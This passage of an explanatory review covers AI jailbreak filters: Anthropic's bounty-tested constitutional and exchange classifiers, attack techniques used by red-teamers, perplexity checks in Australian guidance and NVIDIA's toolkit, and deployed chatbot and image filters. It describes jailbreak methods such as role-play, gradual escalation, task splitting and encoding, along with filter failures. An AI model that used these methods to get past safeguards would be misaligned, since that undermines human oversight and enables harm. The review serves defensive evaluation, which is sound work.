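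Stories are also less useful for attacking image generators. A chatbot can treat a fictional setting as background and still answer the question inside it, while an image generator draws the setting too. Zhao and colleagues tried a chatbot attack that builds up a harmless context over several messages. On 1,000 I2P prompts, it succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 26.8% for their own method, which adds no story. Semantic jailbreaks that rely on framing are therefore a harder problem for language models, and a good score on image prompts is weak evidence that a filter can stop them.

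The failures carry over better to text models. A list of forbidden words misses synonyms in any kind of prompt, and without further training, the distance between embeddings mostly reflects subject matter, whether the output is text or a picture. Latent Guard improved because it learned from pairs of prompts that differed only in the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's classifiers on a similar principle.

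A chatbot user can make do with a coded answer, but someone who wants a forbidden picture usually needs the forbidden content to be visible, and a good classifier can in principle detect anything a person can see. Checking images should therefore be easier than checking text once attackers write fluently, although the 17-concept checker was too crude to benefit from this.

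## Human red-teaming and deployed systems

Most of the tests so far used collected attacks or automated searches. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic has published two large red-teaming studies of filters that read meaning, and company documents describe some of the filters that products now use.

### Anthropic's first bounty program

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, check the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another. To test them, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. They worried most about universal jailbreaks because a non-expert needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

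The red-teamers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points on a checklist of key information as answers from a model without safeguards did.

About 183 people actively took part in the red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though the estimate relies partly on self-reporting and may be too high. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave.

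However, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and the strictness probably explains part of the result.

The study's better-known figures for refusals and computing come from a later version of the system, which used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics and covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the full range of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%. The red-teamers hadn't targeted either improved version, so no system in the study had both a low refusal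 rate and thousands of hours of human testing.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each classifier contributed, using a random sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input filter and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input filter therefore stopped about six out of seven attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. The red-teamers had written these prompts to get past both classifiers, so this was a harder test than a collection of old jailbreaks. But many had softened their questions so much that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

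One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

### Checking the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, describe a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing of the old system had revealed attacks that hid the request or disguised the answer, so they replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. It checks the prompt before the model starts to answer, so it can block an obvious attack as early as an input filter would, and it keeps checking while the model writes.

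The researchers counted a serious failure whenever an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half the old system's, but 15 failures in total are too few to show that it is better.

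Suppose both systems were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each failure would have a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The chance that it would have at most 2 of the 15 is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.245<sup>k</sup> × 0.755<sup>15−k</sup>, for k = 0, 1 and 2

which comes to 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163, or about 0.25. Chance alone would favor the exchange classifier this much about one time in four. The calculation also assumes that the failures were independent. If one person found several related weaknesses, chance differences could be larger still.

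The discovery times also favor the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported taking an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did this, and it took 100 hours to find. A single attack is weak evidence of how long the next one would take, though. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

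Two later versions that also read the whole exchange provide more evidence. Red-teamers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries to one version and a single serious failure in 198,000 queries to the other. All three exchange-based systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favor about one time in 22. This is fairly good evidence that the newer systems are harder to break, but weaker evidence that reading the exchange is the reason, because Anthropic also updated the classifiers, replaced half the questions and changed the rewards.

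### Two stages to save computing

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a first stage in front of it that needs less computing. This stage screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. It can be oversensitive because a flag at this stage only leads to another check.

In the final version, the first stage was a linear probe, which computed a weighted sum of the protected model's internal numbers as the model processed and generated text. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe added almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined both scores with roughly equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did,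 so each could correct some of the other's errors.

Anthropic trained the probe on harmful and harmless exchanges, so it can also send a fluent jailbreak to the second stage, unlike the entropy gate that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested.

| System | Computing, relative to the old system | Serious failures | Queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
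| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds around 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the old one added about 25%, as in the 2025 study. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, and no attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

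In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than reading the prompt and answer together. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, although most flags could be mistaken if attacks are rare enough.

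The bounty programs probably understate what the best attackers can do. Experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe. Cunningham and colleagues write that this took substantial effort and automated tools. They don't report a similar attempt on the final system.

### What disguise costs the attacker

When an attacker has to disguise a request or an answer, the task becomes harder for the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other.

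Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. One attack therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about 85%. The lost accuracy matters most to people who can't check the answers. If each step of a ten-step procedure had an independent 50% chance of being right, all ten would be right about once in a thousand tries.

A filter that reads meaning can thus reduce the harm from attacks that get past it, because hiding what an answer means makes the answer harder to write. Making a suffix look more natural doesn't have this effect, and in the tests of perplexity filters, attackers often lost little by adapting.

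This protection may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the large gap between the two attacks suggests others could do less damage to the model's answers. Neither attack used a disguise that makes sense only with the prompt, so the test doesn't show how much that kind would damage the answers. More capable models may also lose less accuracy under the same disguises.

### What human attackers send

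Sharma and colleagues surveyed their red-teamers about the techniques they used. The red-teamers gave the model roles to play, escalated gradually over several messages and broke harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. They also tried well-known templates, encoded text, text inside images and help from other language models. The researchers don't mention optimized gibberish in their summary.

The most successful reports mainly relied on rewording questions to sound harmless, or on getting very long answers that scored points on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these red-teamers had mostly exploited the scoring instead of defeating the classifiers. That seems right for the long answers, which often contained much tangential material. It is less clear for the reworded questions, because a harmless-sounding question that gets useful instructions has beaten the filter.

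A perplexity filter would probably have missed the reworded questions and most of the role-playing. It might have caught some encoded text, which can look as strange as an adversarial suffix. It wouldn't have checked text inside images.

People might avoid optimized attacks for practical reasons. An outsider usually has to search for a suffix on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one. Writing a story takes no special equipment. Human contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues got past a small detector without being told it was there.

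Automated attacks also no longer necessarily consist of unnatural text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with jailbreaks written by other AI models, including GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses for this purpose. Some of these models converse with Astra and change their approach after each answer. Attacks like these are usually fluent.

OpenAI scores the conversational tests by whether Astra withstands all of a given number of attempts. This standard is demanding because even if each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, Astra would fail a test of 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. The tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, so they measure how well the model itself resists attacks, not how well the filters do.

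These sources show which methods capable attackers choose when someone pays them or builds them for the task, but not how often each method appears in everyday traffic. A bounty hunter with ten set questions may behave quite differently from a bored teenager or a criminal. Sharma and colleagues also don't give counts for the techniques in their survey. Skilled people don't seem to try optimized gibberish first, but only counts from a company's logs could show how common it is.

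### Perplexity in Australia's security manual

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, publishes an information security manual of numbered controls. One of them, ISM-1924, once recommended that applications built on language models "evaluate the sentence perplexity of user prompts" to detect adversarial suffixes. This wording appeared in the March 2025 edition of the agency's *Guidelines for software development* (2025) and dated from June 2024, when gibberish suffixes were still the best-known automated attack.

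The current edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), last updated in September, no longer mentions perplexity. ISM-1924 now applies to all generative AI applications and calls for prompts to be checked for "adversarial inputs or suffixes," without naming a method. The agency made the change in September 2025. Its *September 2025 changes* (2025) explains that the control now covers more applications and more kinds of attack, but doesn't mention dropping perplexity, so the reason for dropping it isn't clear. A company could still use a perplexity filter to look for suffixes, but the filter alone would be a poor way to meet the broader wording.

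Other controls in the current edition address weaknesses that an input filter leaves open. ISM-2094 calls for applications to filter output too, so that they don't expose sensitive data. Two more call for limiting how quickly users can send queries and for hiding exact confidence scores. Companies that applied these to their filters would make adaptive searches like those of Nasr and colleagues harder to run.

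AI agents fetch text from websites, emails and documents, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that checking and cleaning this text can't be relied on to make it trustworthy. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions, so that a planted instruction does less damage if it gets through.

### Perplexity in NVIDIA's toolkit

NVIDIA still offers two perplexity checks in its chatbot toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. According to NVIDIA, the one that examines the beginning and end of a prompt caught 49 of 50 optimized attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%.

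The detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks. All but one were bound to reach it. The low false-alarm rate is more informative, but NVIDIA measured it on an English dataset and warns that it will be much higher for code and other languages.

The toolkit's other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. It therefore flags long, predictable prompts, which are nearly the opposite of gibberish. This makes some sense because many handwritten jailbreaks are long, fluent templates, but reports, contracts and the instructions that companies write for their own chatbots are also long and fluent. On a mixed collection, the check caught 31% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. Some of those false alarms were jailbreaks mislabeled as harmless, and many others looked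 like system prompts. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering.

In the setup NVIDIA recommends, the two checks took an average of 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor but 2 seconds on an ordinary processor, a delay that a chatbot user would notice.

NVIDIA has also moved toward trained detectors with *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a separate model that developers can use with the same toolkit. The model's documentation cites the embedding study by Galinkin and Sablotny.

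### Filters in current chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic now protect their leading models with several checks that depend on meaning. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system for GPT-5 in which a fast classifier first detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and only those conversations go to a more compute-intensive check. The first stage has to detect the topic but not the jailbreak, so an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent.

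OpenAI later added classifiers that read the internal activations of two GPT-5.6 models and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also scans certain conversations in real time and uses other systems to look for patterns across conversations that wouldn't be visible in any single message. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes combining trained refusals, classifiers and later investigation of misuse.

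OpenAI also uses information about the sender. With GPT-6 Astra, it can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. That could help tell a nurse from a poisoner who sends the same question. But it requires OpenAI to keep track of its users, and anyone it wrongly flags will get more refusals.

Anthropic accepts more false alarms in fields where it considers misuse especially dangerous. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic's classifiers check for both sensitive biology requests and harmful answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected the classifiers to flag many legitimate questions, and it sent those questions to a less capable model. A biologist whose legitimate question triggered the filter could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

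For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers. It had found no jailbreak of critical severity. The classifiers caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The 0.05% flag rate on Sonnet 4.5 is a poor guide to how often classifiers trigger on these later models, because the models are more capable and the classifiers cover more than weapons.

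These companies withhold some details of their safeguards to make them harder to attack. Neither Constitutional Classifiers study describes a perplexity check, but Anthropic may still use one.

### Filters in image and video products

The main commercial image and video services also check both prompts and outputs. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator, lists classifiers that examine prompts, frames of the finished video and transcripts of its audio.

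OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks. A language model first checks whether the request breaks OpenAI's rules. If the request passes, a second model, trained to reason about the rules and the user's intent, checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator. The second model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion's simpler checker compared a picture with 17 stored concepts. OpenAI's card doesn't mention perplexity.

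OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table compares two versions of the Images 2.5 model with its predecessor.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

More than three-quarters of the prompts led to a safe picture, so the filters had fewer than a quarter of them to stop. Of the Sunburst prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, the system blocked about 95%. The differences in how often users would have seen an unsafe picture are small enough to be due to chance.

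The results also vary by topic. For sexual content, the system blocked 89% of the Sunburst prompts and let an unsafe picture through for 0.52%. The reported percentages fit a set of about 193 prompts, so the 0.52% is probably one picture. For crime and other wrongdoing, the system let an unsafe picture through for 2.86% of the prompts.

OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts each check blocked, so the test can't show whether checking the prompt adds much to checking the picture. The test also used a fixed set of prompts and automatic grading. An attacker who could keep rewording a request after each refusal might do considerably better than 1%. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows that the company has since released Images 2.6, so these figures describe an older version.
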